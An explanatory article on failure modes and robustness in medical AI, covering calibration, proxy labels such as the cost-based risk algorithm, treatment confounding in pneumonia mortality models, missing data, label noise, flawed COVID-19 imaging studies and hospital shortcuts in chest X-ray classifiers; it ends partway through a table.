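# How medical AI fails and how robust it is, from data collection to deployment

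## What medical AI is, how it is built, and what counts as failure

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that finds patterns in data from past patients and applies them to new ones. Its output may be a category (fracture or no fracture), a probability, or text. Developers build most of these systems with machine learning. They use an algorithm to fit a mathematical model to many examples instead of writing rules by hand. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) listed over 1,250 AI-enabled medical devices in its public database as of July 2025, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025).

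Every medical AI system makes mistakes, and researchers can learn little from a single one. A failure mode is a recurring way of giving wrong or harmful results that has an identifiable cause. For example, a classifier might miss most of the fractures imaged on one make of portable scanner. If it instead missed two fractures in a hundred at random, those misses would count toward its error rate but would not be a failure mode. Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance when inputs, patients or conditions differ from those it was built on.

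Three kinds of system come up repeatedly. One is the image classifier, which takes a picture and returns a category or a probability. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes one, a deep neural network (a model with many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights) trained on 17,587 hip X-rays from 6,768 patients to predict hip fracture.

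A risk score instead uses data from the electronic health record, the hospital's digital file of a patient's measurements, orders, notes and billing codes. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* examines one such score, MUST-Plus, which the Mount Sinai Health System in New York uses to predict which patients are malnourished.

A language model takes in and produces text. In a note-writing tool, the input is a transcript of a consultation and the output is a draft of the doctor's note. Language models are foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Their errors differ from those of the other two systems, since a draft note can be fluent and mostly right but still contain a symptom the patient never mentioned.

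### From a clinical problem to a retired model

FDA's *Artificial Intelligence & Medical Products* (2024) lists the stages of a system's life in order: ideation and design, data acquisition, preparation, model development and evaluation, deployment, monitoring, and maintenance. Tazbaz and Nicol's *A Lifecycle Management Approach toward Delivering Safe, Effective AI-enabled Health Care* adds a final stage, retirement.

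Developers first choose the problem. According to *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), they must decide what quantity to predict, which inputs to predict it from, how to measure both, and which loss function to use. A loss function is a formula that scores how far a prediction is from the recorded answer. These choices are as much medical as technical. For example, a malnutrition model could predict a dietitian's diagnosis or a billing code, and the two would identify different patients.

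Developers then collect data, usually from archives that hospitals filled for other purposes, and attach to each case a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. The label is often a stand-in for the truth. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) found labels that came from prescriptions, from the consensus of several human readers, and from software that extracts diagnoses from text because there were too many cases to annotate by hand.

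For training, developers split the cases at random into three parts with no overlap. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss on the training part. Developers compare different models and settings on the middle part, which machine-learning researchers confusingly call the validation set (in medicine, validation means testing a finished model). The last part, the test set, stays out of all this, and yields the test error

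(1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the prediction for case i, yᵢ its label, L the loss and n the number of test cases. A model that has fitted the random noise in its training data will do worse here than in training, which is known as overfitting. But the test error is a good forecast of error in practice only if future patients resemble the ones already collected. A difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use is a distribution shift, and shifts come in several types.

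Deployment connects the model to live data, often with nobody checking the inputs. Some hospitals first run a silent trial, in which the model processes current patients' data but clinicians do not see its output. Once the model is in use, staff can monitor it by logging its inputs and predictions and comparing the predictions with what happened to the patients. If performance gets worse, they can adjust the model, retrain it, or withdraw it.

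### Sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and calibration

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard performance measures to one model, ADNEX, which estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data cover 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour and 460 a benign one.

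Someone has to choose a threshold to turn a probability into a decision. For ADNEX, a common recommendation is to perform the more extensive operation when the predicted risk of cancer is 10% or higher. Choosing 10% is a value judgement, because it means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one on a woman with cancer. At this threshold, the model flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours, so its sensitivity (the share of sick patients that a test flags) was 95%. It cleared 296 of the 460 benign tumours, so its specificity (the share of healthy patients that a test clears) was 64%.

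A woman whom the model has flagged wants to know how likely she is to have the disease, which neither number measures. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, was 414 of 578, or 72%. This value depends heavily on how common the disease is. Van Calster and colleagues report that only 10% of tumours are malignant in hospitals without a specialist cancer unit. At that rate, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would fall to about 23%.

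The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. Matching each of the 434 women who have cancer with each of the 460 who do not gives 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs. The AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the model gave the woman with cancer the higher risk. ADNEX scored 0.91, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The name comes from an equivalent calculation, which plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every possible threshold and measures the area under the curve.

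Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Among patients given a risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should turn out to have the disease. The crudest check compares totals, and ADNEX did poorly on it, with 23% more cancers in the data than its probabilities added up to. A finer check fits the line

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

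The calibration slope is b, ideally 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. Overfitting produces this pattern. The calibration intercept is the value of a when b is held at 1, and it should be 0. A negative value means that the model overestimates risk, and a positive value means that it underestimates risk. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, close to ideal, and an intercept of 0.81. Taken at face value, that intercept multiplies the odds by e^0.81, or about 2.2, so a woman told that her risk was 10% had a risk nearer 20%, an error that the AUROC of 0.91 does not measure.

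### A model that doubles every risk

A made-up example shows why. A model predicts exactly twice the true risk for each of 1,000 patients, who fall into three groups. Doctors give the treatment at a risk of 20% or more.

| Patients | True risk | Predicted risk | Expected cases | Treat, by true risk? | Treat, by the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 5% | 10% | 40 | No | No |
| 100 | 15% | 30% | 15 | No | Yes |
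| 100 | 30% | 60% | 30 | Yes | Yes |

Doubling changes nobody's place in the order. The AUROC depends only on that order, so it is 0.69 for the true risks and 0.69 for the doubled ones. Yet the model sends 200 patients to treatment where the true risks would send 100. (The factor of two in treatments is a feature of these groups. The number of extra patients depends on how many have a true risk between 10% and 20%, and with nobody in that range the doubling would do no harm at this threshold.)

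Net benefit accounts for the extra treatment by taking the number of true positives and subtracting the number of false positives multiplied by t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, each false positive therefore subtracts one quarter. With the true risks, doctors treat 30 patients who have the disease and 70 who do not, for a net benefit of 30 − 70/4 = 12.5 per 1,000 patients. With the doubled risks, they treat 45 who have the disease and 155 who do not, which halves the net benefit to 45 − 155/4 = 6.25, although the model's AUROC is unchanged.

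Something similar has happened with real models. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which other researchers had tested on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had one of 0.771, so NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better. But it overestimated risk, and QRISK2 did not. At the traditional threshold of 20%, NICE Framingham would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and QRISK2 would select 110.

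This kind of miscalibration is fairly easy to repair once someone has checked for it, because a simple correction can rescale the predictions without changing their order. However, *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, reports that systematic appraisals across medicine have repeatedly found that calibration is the performance measure studies of machine-learning models most often omit.

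### Where the test patients come from

All of these numbers describe a model's performance on a particular set of patients, and the choice of patients matters as much as the choice of measure. Internal validation tests the model on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Temporal validation uses patients from a later period. External validation uses patients from a different institution. Terms vary, and Van Calster and colleagues call testing at another location "geographic validation" and use "external" for both geographic and temporal validation. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, treats internal validation as the minimum requirement and temporal validation as a weak design.

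A test can be internal even when its data come from many hospitals. *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of tools that predict hard gallbladder operations, classifies studies that pooled several hospitals' patients and then split them at random as internal validation, because the same hospitals supply both the training and test data. By that rule, the hip-fracture classifier's AUROC of 0.78 is an internal result, because its developers drew the test set at random from X-rays pooled across multiple sites.

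Even a good external validation result shows only how a model performed in one place at one time. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that patients and measurements vary between hospitals and change over the years.

### Robust to what?

Freiesleben and Grote mention an image classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that performed as well as certified ophthalmologists during training. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the photographs because staff had taken them in poor light. Whether the classifier was robust depends on which change in conditions is meant. It may have worked well for older patients or with a different camera, but it was not robust to poor lighting.

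Freiesleben and Grote turn this into a definition with four parts: a target T that should stay stable, a modifier M that changes, a domain D of changes that count, and a tolerance α. The target is robust to the modifier if, for every m in D,

d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α,

where d measures distance and do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier to the value m, as in an experiment. For the hip classifier, T could be the AUROC, M the scanner, D the four scanner models that a hospital owns, and α a change of 0.03. The claim is now one that a test can refute. It also covers nothing outside D, such as a fifth scanner bought next year.

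Whether a model counts as robust can depend on the target chosen. Suppose a model that predicts the true risks in the table moves to a hospital where every group's risk is half as high. Its AUROC falls only from 0.69 to 0.68, so it would count as robust if AUROC were the target, even though every predicted risk is now twice the true risk.

Researchers have used the word "robustness" for many different things. Balendran and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2023, included 274 records, and sorted the meanings they found into eight concepts, which they placed along the lifecycle.

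| Stage | Concept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and preparation | Input perturbations and alterations | Blur, rotation or compression of an image |
| | Missing data | A measurement absent from the record |
| | Label noise | Experts who disagree on the diagnosis |
| | Imbalanced data | Deaths making up only 11% of COVID-19 outcomes |
| Model development | Feature extraction and selection | Ultrasound features that vary with the contrast setting |
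| | Model specification and learning | Results that depend on the training settings |
| Validation and deployment | External data and domain shift | A new scanner, age group or type of admission |
| | Adversarial attacks | An image that someone has altered to change the prediction |

Many records dealt with more than one model, data type or concept, so Balendran and colleagues counted combinations of these, 526 in all. Input perturbations were the most studied concept, with 142 combinations (27%), and imbalanced data the least, with 15 (3%). These percentages show how much researchers studied each problem, not how often it harms patients, and researchers can blur an image much more easily than they can obtain a second hospital's records. The search terms also favoured papers that used words such as "robust", "noise" and "perturbation", so the search may have missed work on the same problems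 under other names. It also ended too early to include foundation models. None of the eight concepts covers how a model's predictions can change the way doctors treat patients, and therefore the data the model later receives.

Research of this kind examines why models of a given type fail, and its findings are meant to apply to many models at once. A regulator or a hospital needs to know whether a particular product works for its intended use, meaning the patients, task, users and setting for which it was cleared. That requires evidence about the product itself, in the hands of the people who will use it. In *Before the Clinic*, Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) make a similar distinction between what a development team can build and check in advance, including robustness, and the clinical evaluation that follows. General findings about a type of model and evidence about a specific product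 cannot replace each other. For example, a product may do well at its intended task as long as the scanner stays the same, even though models of its type are known to fail when the scanner changes. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues also warn that good discrimination (the ranking ability that AUROC measures) and good calibration do not establish that a model is fit to guide decisions about surgery.

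## Failures that begin in data collection and labelling

Hospitals keep records to treat patients and get paid, so the records depend on what staff did as well as how ill the patients were. A blood test is in the record because a doctor thought it worth ordering, and a patient may have survived because of the treatment. A model can predict its labels accurately and still give harmful results if the labels or inputs mean something other than what its users assume. Testing the model on held-out patients will not reveal the problem if their records have the same fault.

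### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

Many US health systems run programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex illnesses. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if the algorithm gave them a risk score above the 97th percentile.

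The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital used this prediction to measure how much care the patient needed. A label that stands in for the quantity of interest is called a proxy label.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested for bias with a version of calibration. For a risk score R and an outcome Y, they looked for

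E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

which means that Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. When Y was cost, the algorithm came close to passing. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But when Y was health, it failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

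The algorithm could pass one test and fail the other because Black patients generated an average of $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose, to simplify, that each condition leads to $2,000 of spending for a White patient and $1,500 for a Black patient. A model that predicts costs perfectly will give the same score, $6,000, to a White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four, so more accurate cost predictions would not help.

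In the simulation that produced the study's best-known figure, Obermeyer and colleagues swapped a White patient just above the cut-off for a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase overstates what a new label alone could achieve, because the simulation used the patients' actual health, which a model has to predict.

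They also trained three new models, each to predict a different label, on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model scored highest.

| Label the model learned to predict | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
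| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients, with the same kinds of input and the same training method. The manufacturer then repeated the bias analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, and a label that combined health with cost reduced this gap by 84%.

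Doctors made the final decision about enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

The improved label counts a chronic condition only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so it will still underestimate Black patients' needs if they are less likely to be diagnosed. The blood pressure and laboratory results make it hard to explain the gap as an artifact of diagnosis codes, although these results also exist only for patients who were tested.

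### Why asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One method produced rules that people could read. According to one rule, patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death.

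The pattern was real. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017), a set of lecture slides, gives another reason, that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

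The data could show only the risk of death under the care that patients had received. To decide whom to send home, a doctor needs a different quantity:

what the data show: P(death | patient, usual care)

what the decision needs: P(death | patient, do(treat at home)).

Suppose that 20% of patients with asthma would die if treated at home, but only 5% die in intensive care. If nearly all of them go to intensive care, the data will show a risk of about 5%, which is below the 11% death rate for all patients in the dataset that Caruana and colleagues analysed. A hospital that relied on the model might send these patients home without the treatment that had kept their risk low. The model would still score well on held-out patients, because those with asthma had also been in intensive care.

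The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a visible weight. But the researchers judged the networks too risky to use on patients. They knew how to fix the asthma problem, for example by retraining without asthma patients, but they worried that a network might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see, such as a lower predicted risk for pregnant women because they too had received aggressive treatment. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could find the weight responsible and change it.

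Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where g converts a probability to log odds, β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one input raises or lowers the risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of inputs. They trained it on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUROC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a method whose predictions are much harder to trace. So on this dataset, readability did not cost any accuracy.

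The new model also predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, but an expert can delete the model's asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. They suspected the same cause but had not confirmed it.

Deleting the asthma term doesn't fully correct the model, because it then treats asthma as irrelevant, when untreated asthma patients are at much higher risk. The expert has to estimate the correct value, because the data contain few such patients and withholding care to observe more would be unethical. Someone must also notice the error. That was fairly easy here because the asthma rule contradicted medical knowledge, but a treatment effect that looked plausible could go unnoticed.

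Whether the original model needs repair depends on its use. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) describes it as a good model for a health insurer. An insurer wants to know how patients will fare under usual care, and the data recorded how patients fared under that care.

### Missing tests and biased measurements

The pneumonia data also listed blood urea nitrogen, a blood test that can indicate kidney damage, as 0 for most patients. A 0 meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. The model learned to associate a 0 with a lower risk of death. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors typically did not order the test for patients who seemed healthy.

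About 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, and none had one between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had treated everything in that range as normal and coded it as 0. If a hospital entered a real heart rate of 80, the model would receive a value that did not appear in its training data.

A missing test result can also mean that a patient is very ill. Sáez, Ferri and García-Gómez (2024), in *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health*, give the example of COVID-19 patients who lack laboratory results from their emergency admission because staff rushed them to intensive care. When the absence of a value gives information about the patient's condition, statisticians call it informative missingness.

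How to handle a gap depends on what caused it. Let M = 1 if a value is missing, and let x_obs be the recorded data and x_mis the missing value. The value is missing at random if

P(M = 1 | x_obs, x_mis) = P(M = 1 | x_obs).

In other words, once the recorded data are taken into account, the chance that the value is missing does not depend on the value itself. If the equation does not hold, the value is missing not at random. (There is also a simpler case, missing completely at random, in which the chance depends on nothing about the patient, as when a laboratory drops a tube.)

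Imagine an emergency department that records every patient's temperature. Nurses measure lactate, a blood marker that can rise in severe illness, in everyone with a fever and in a random half of the others. The lactate values are then missing at random. Among patients without a fever, tested and untested patients will have similar average lactate levels, so a developer can estimate the missing values from the recorded ones.

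Now suppose that doctors order the test when a patient looks unwell, and nobody records that impression. At any given temperature, untested patients will tend to have lower lactate than tested ones. The values are missing not at random, and estimates based on the tested patients will be too high. A developer cannot tell from the data alone which of the two situations applies, because the values needed to do so are missing. Someone has to ask the staff how they decide when to order the test.

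A common remedy for missing test results is to give the model an extra input that records whether each test was done. This often improves predictions because it lets the model use the doctor's suspicion, but it also makes the model depend on the habits of the doctors who ordered the tests. If the hospital starts measuring lactate in everyone, having a result no longer indicates that a doctor was concerned. In a live system, a sudden change in how often an input is missing can therefore be a warning sign. A model that mostly detects a doctor's suspicion also gives that doctor little new information.

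Some measurements are consistently wrong in one direction. Pulse oximeters, which clip onto a finger and estimate blood oxygen from the light that passes through it, tend to overestimate oxygen in patients with darker skin. A model that uses these readings will tend to underestimate how ill these patients are. If the label also comes from the oximeter (say, "oxygen fell below 90%"), the test set will contain the same error, and the model may appear to work equally well for everyone. Comparing the readings with oxygen measured directly in arterial blood would reveal the error.

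### Random and systematic label errors

Labels can also be wrong, which machine-learning researchers call label noise. Balendran and colleagues found that researchers studied it most often in work on images, where it accounted for 23% of the combinations they counted. Software that extracts labels from radiologists' reports can misread them, and expert readers disagree most when no tissue sample exists to settle the diagnosis. A label for a whole image may also be wrong for parts of it. For example, if a developer cuts a microscope slide labelled "cancer" into small patches and gives every patch that label, many may contain only healthy tissue.

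The harm these errors do depends on whether they are random or systematic. Random errors are equally likely for every patient with the same true diagnosis, while systematic errors are more common for some kinds of patient or image.

In a hypothetical set of chest X-rays, 20% of emergency patients and 25% of ward patients have pneumonia. In one version, a clerical error reverses 10% of all labels at random. In another, emergency radiologists often write "pneumonia not excluded", and the labelling software wrongly records this as a diagnosis in 10% of the emergency patients who do not have pneumonia.

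| | Emergency patients | Ward patients |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of pneumonia | 20% | 25% |
| Rate in the labels, 10% reversed at random | 26% | 30% |
| Rate in the labels, software error in emergency reports | 28% | 25% |

If random errors reverse a fraction r of the labels, a true risk p appears in the labels as r + (1 − 2r)p. As long as r is below one half, a higher true risk still gives a higher apparent risk, so the ward patients still correctly rank higher. The errors shrink the apparent difference between the groups, so a small dataset may not show it, but with enough data the model can recover the correct ranking.

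The software error puts the groups in the wrong order, and collecting more data does not correct it. With 100 emergency patients, the estimate of 28% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. With 10,000 patients, the standard error shrinks to about 0.45 points, but the estimate is still 28% when the truth is 20%. A test set labelled by the same software would not reveal the error either, and a model that had learned the error would score higher on that test set.

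Even when label errors are random, more data solves only part of the problem. The model ranks patients correctly but learns risks of 26% and 30% instead of 20% and 25%, so it remains miscalibrated. A developer who knows the error rate can reverse the formula to recover the true risks. One way to estimate that rate is to check a small set of labels carefully.

Asking several experts to label each image has the same limit. If three readers each mislabel 10% of images, independently of one another, their majority vote will be wrong on only 2.8%. But if all three trained at the same hospital and learned to overlook the same kind of subtle fracture, voting will not correct the error.

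### The COVID-19 imaging models of 2020

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers built hundreds of models to diagnose the disease or predict its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. Many used public datasets that volunteers had assembled in a hurry. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020.

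| Stage of the review | Papers |
|---|---|
| Found by the search | 2,212 |
| Left after removing duplicates | 2,150 |
| Relevant, judging by title and abstract | 415 |
| Relevant, judging by the full text | 319 |
| Documented well enough to review in detail | 61 |
| Describing a model of potential clinical use | 0 |

Most of the 258 papers rejected at the documentation stage did not explain their methods well enough for others to reproduce them. For example, of the 215 rejected papers on deep neural networks, 61% did not adequately describe how the final model was chosen. Roberts and colleagues stress that these rejections were not a judgement on the algorithms. Even among the 61 papers that passed, 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, and the other seven had an unclear risk.

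Sixteen of the 61 papers used a collection of pneumonia X-rays from children aged one to five as their comparison group, and most of the sixteen did not mention that the patients were children. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could separate the two groups by telling children from adults, without learning anything about COVID-19.

Other faults came from the way people had put the datasets together:

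- Anyone could upload images to many of the repositories, and nobody guaranteed that a "COVID-19" image came from a patient with a confirmed infection. (Open uploads also leave room for deliberate corruption.)
- Images taken from publications probably over-represented severe or unusual cases, while the most useful model would catch the disease early.
- Contributors had often compressed the images and removed the technical details, so researchers could not check whether a model depended on the scanner.
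- Some datasets were assembled from other datasets and released under a new name. Roberts and colleagues call these "Frankenstein datasets". One of them combined several collections without its makers realising that one collection already contained another.

This kind of overlap can put the same image in both the training and test data. Thirteen of the 61 papers reported external validation, but one of them used an "external" dataset that included both training datasets.

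Combining sources creates another problem, even when they don't overlap. If all the positive images come from one collection and all the negative ones from another, any difference between the collections predicts the label. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* calls this "near worst-case confounding", and it lets a model learn an image's source as a shortcut.

Many studies used PCR results as the correct labels, although PCR misses some infections, and then compared their model's accuracy with that of PCR. This comparison cannot show that a model is better than PCR, because every disagreement counts as the model's mistake. In other studies, doctors had diagnosed the comparison patients from the same images that the model later received, which makes a model look better than it is.

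Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that their strict criteria excluded several papers from high-impact journals for poor documentation, and that some preprints might have passed after revision. The review covers the first nine months of the pandemic, so it does not estimate how many medical AI models are unusable today. But the faults it lists could also arise outside the pandemic, wherever developers combine public data without tracing its source.

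### Standards for documenting datasets

Researchers who used the childhood pneumonia images could have avoided the mistake by checking the patients' ages, which would have been easy if every copy of the dataset had come with a clear description. *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications*, a review of literature since 2015 on what such descriptions should contain, found only one relevant record from 2015 and a steep increase after 2018.

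The STANDING Together project tried to turn this advice into an agreed standard. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) presents the resulting 29 recommendations. The project used the Delphi method, in which experts vote on draft statements over several rounds. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. According to *Data Fit for Health Equity*, a committee of patients and members of the public guided the work, drawing on their own experience of health inequality.

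Eighteen of the recommendations concern documentation, according to HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025). Under these, the people who compile a dataset should be open about its contents and limitations. Under the other 11, those who use the data should look into how bias could enter during development and evaluate how a dataset's limitations affect different groups of patients.

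A consensus process can establish what experts think a dataset's description should include, but not how many datasets meet that standard or whether models built on well-documented data fail less often. Answering those questions would take repeated audits of datasets in use and a comparison of the models trained on them.

Documentation would help more with some of these failures than with others. A developer could learn from it that the comparison patients were children, that a heart rate of 0 meant "normal", or that software had produced the labels. The asthma problem is harder, because a description of the pneumonia dataset could correctly list asthma as an input and death as the label. To see the danger, a developer would also need to know that hospitals had sent most of the asthma patients to intensive care.

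## Models that learn the hospital instead of the disease

A model trained on accurate, well-documented data can still learn a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no lasting link to the disease. The classic example is the hospital that took the image. If one hospital contributes most of the sick patients, a model can lower its average error by recognising that hospital's X-rays, and its scores will look good until someone tests it elsewhere.

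### How training produces a shortcut

The mechanism is easiest to follow in logistic regression, with its one weight per feature. Training can start with every weight at zero. It then repeatedly changes each weight by a small amount in proportion to

(1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) xᵢⱼ,

where yᵢ is the label of case i (1 for disease, 0 for none), pᵢ is the risk the model currently predicts, and xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in that case. A weight grows if its feature is common among patients whose risk the model underestimates. The formula has no term for what the feature is, so a sign of disease has no advantage over a mark left by the X-ray technician.

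Suppose that half of 1,000 X-rays show pneumonia. A hazy patch in the lung appears in 70% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the others, while one hospital's metal marker appears in 90% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the others. With all weights at zero, every predicted risk is 50%, and the formula gives 0.125 for the patch and 0.175 for the marker. The marker's weight grows faster because the marker predicts pneumonia better in these data. As that weight grows, the errors (yᵢ − pᵢ) shrink for most images, so the patch's weight grows more slowly. The finished model uses both features but depends more on the marker.

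A deep neural network has to find its own features in the pixels, and training changes its weights in whatever direction lowers the average loss. A marker that looks the same in every image may be easier to detect than pneumonia, which varies from patient to patient.

Testing on held-out images from the same hospitals reveals overfitting but not this problem, because the marker predicts the label in those images too.

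### Pneumonia X-rays from three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a patient network at Indiana University. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Part of the gap was real, since most Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable scanners used on inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Labelling probably also contributed, because the software at Mount Sinai counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist explicitly raised it as a possibility.

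The researchers trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They kept the Indiana images for external validation. The table gives the AUROC of each network on each test set.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

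The network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but 0.733 on the NIH part and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part. Within either hospital, it was hardly any better at finding pneumonia than a network trained on that hospital's data alone, so the higher pooled score came from comparing patients across hospitals.

The published counts show how much a model could gain this way without looking at the lungs at all.

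| | X-rays with pneumonia | X-rays without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 14,515 (91.5%) | 27,881 (20.1%) |
| NIH | 1,353 (8.5%) | 110,767 (79.9%) |

A rule could give every Mount Sinai image the same high risk and every NIH image the same low risk. The AUROC compares the scores in pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and it counts a tie as half a correct ranking.

- In 0.915 × 0.799 = 73.1% of pairs, the sick patient is at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at the NIH, so the rule is right.
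- In 0.085 × 0.201 = 1.7% of pairs it is the other way round, and the rule is wrong.
- In the remaining 25.2%, both patients are at the same hospital and the rule gives a tie.

The AUROC is therefore 0.731 + 0.252/2, or about 0.857. Zech and colleagues got 0.861 when they applied such a rule to the test set, where the proportions were slightly different.

The same arithmetic helps explain the 0.931. The pooled network ranked about 80% of the Mount Sinai pairs and 73% of the NIH pairs correctly. To reach 0.931 overall, it must have correctly ranked about 98% of the pairs in which the two patients came from different hospitals. Ranking those pairs well is of little use to a doctor at Mount Sinai, who has to distinguish Mount Sinai patients who have the disease from those who don't.

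The pooled network's AUROC fell from 0.931 on the pooled test set to 0.815 at Indiana. With the threshold set to detect at least 95% of pneumonia cases, it correctly ruled out pneumonia in 71% of the images without it in the pooled test set, but in only 23% of them at Indiana. Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC there runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The pooled test score was a poor predictor of the network's performance at Indiana, but 0.815 was the highest AUROC of the three networks there, so these results do not show that pooling made the network worse at a new hospital.

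### Did the network use the hospital?

Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital system from the image alone. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. Covering the tokens would not have solved the problem. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. Differences in scanning, processing or file compression may affect the whole image.

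A network can identify the hospital, but the pneumonia network may not have used that information. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five training sets. Each set had 10,000 patients from each hospital, and 5% of all patients in the set had pneumonia. The sets differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. The second column below gives the AUROC of a rule that ranks patients by hospital alone, calculated as before.

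| Pneumonia at NIH / Mount Sinai | Hospital alone | Network, pooled test set | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |

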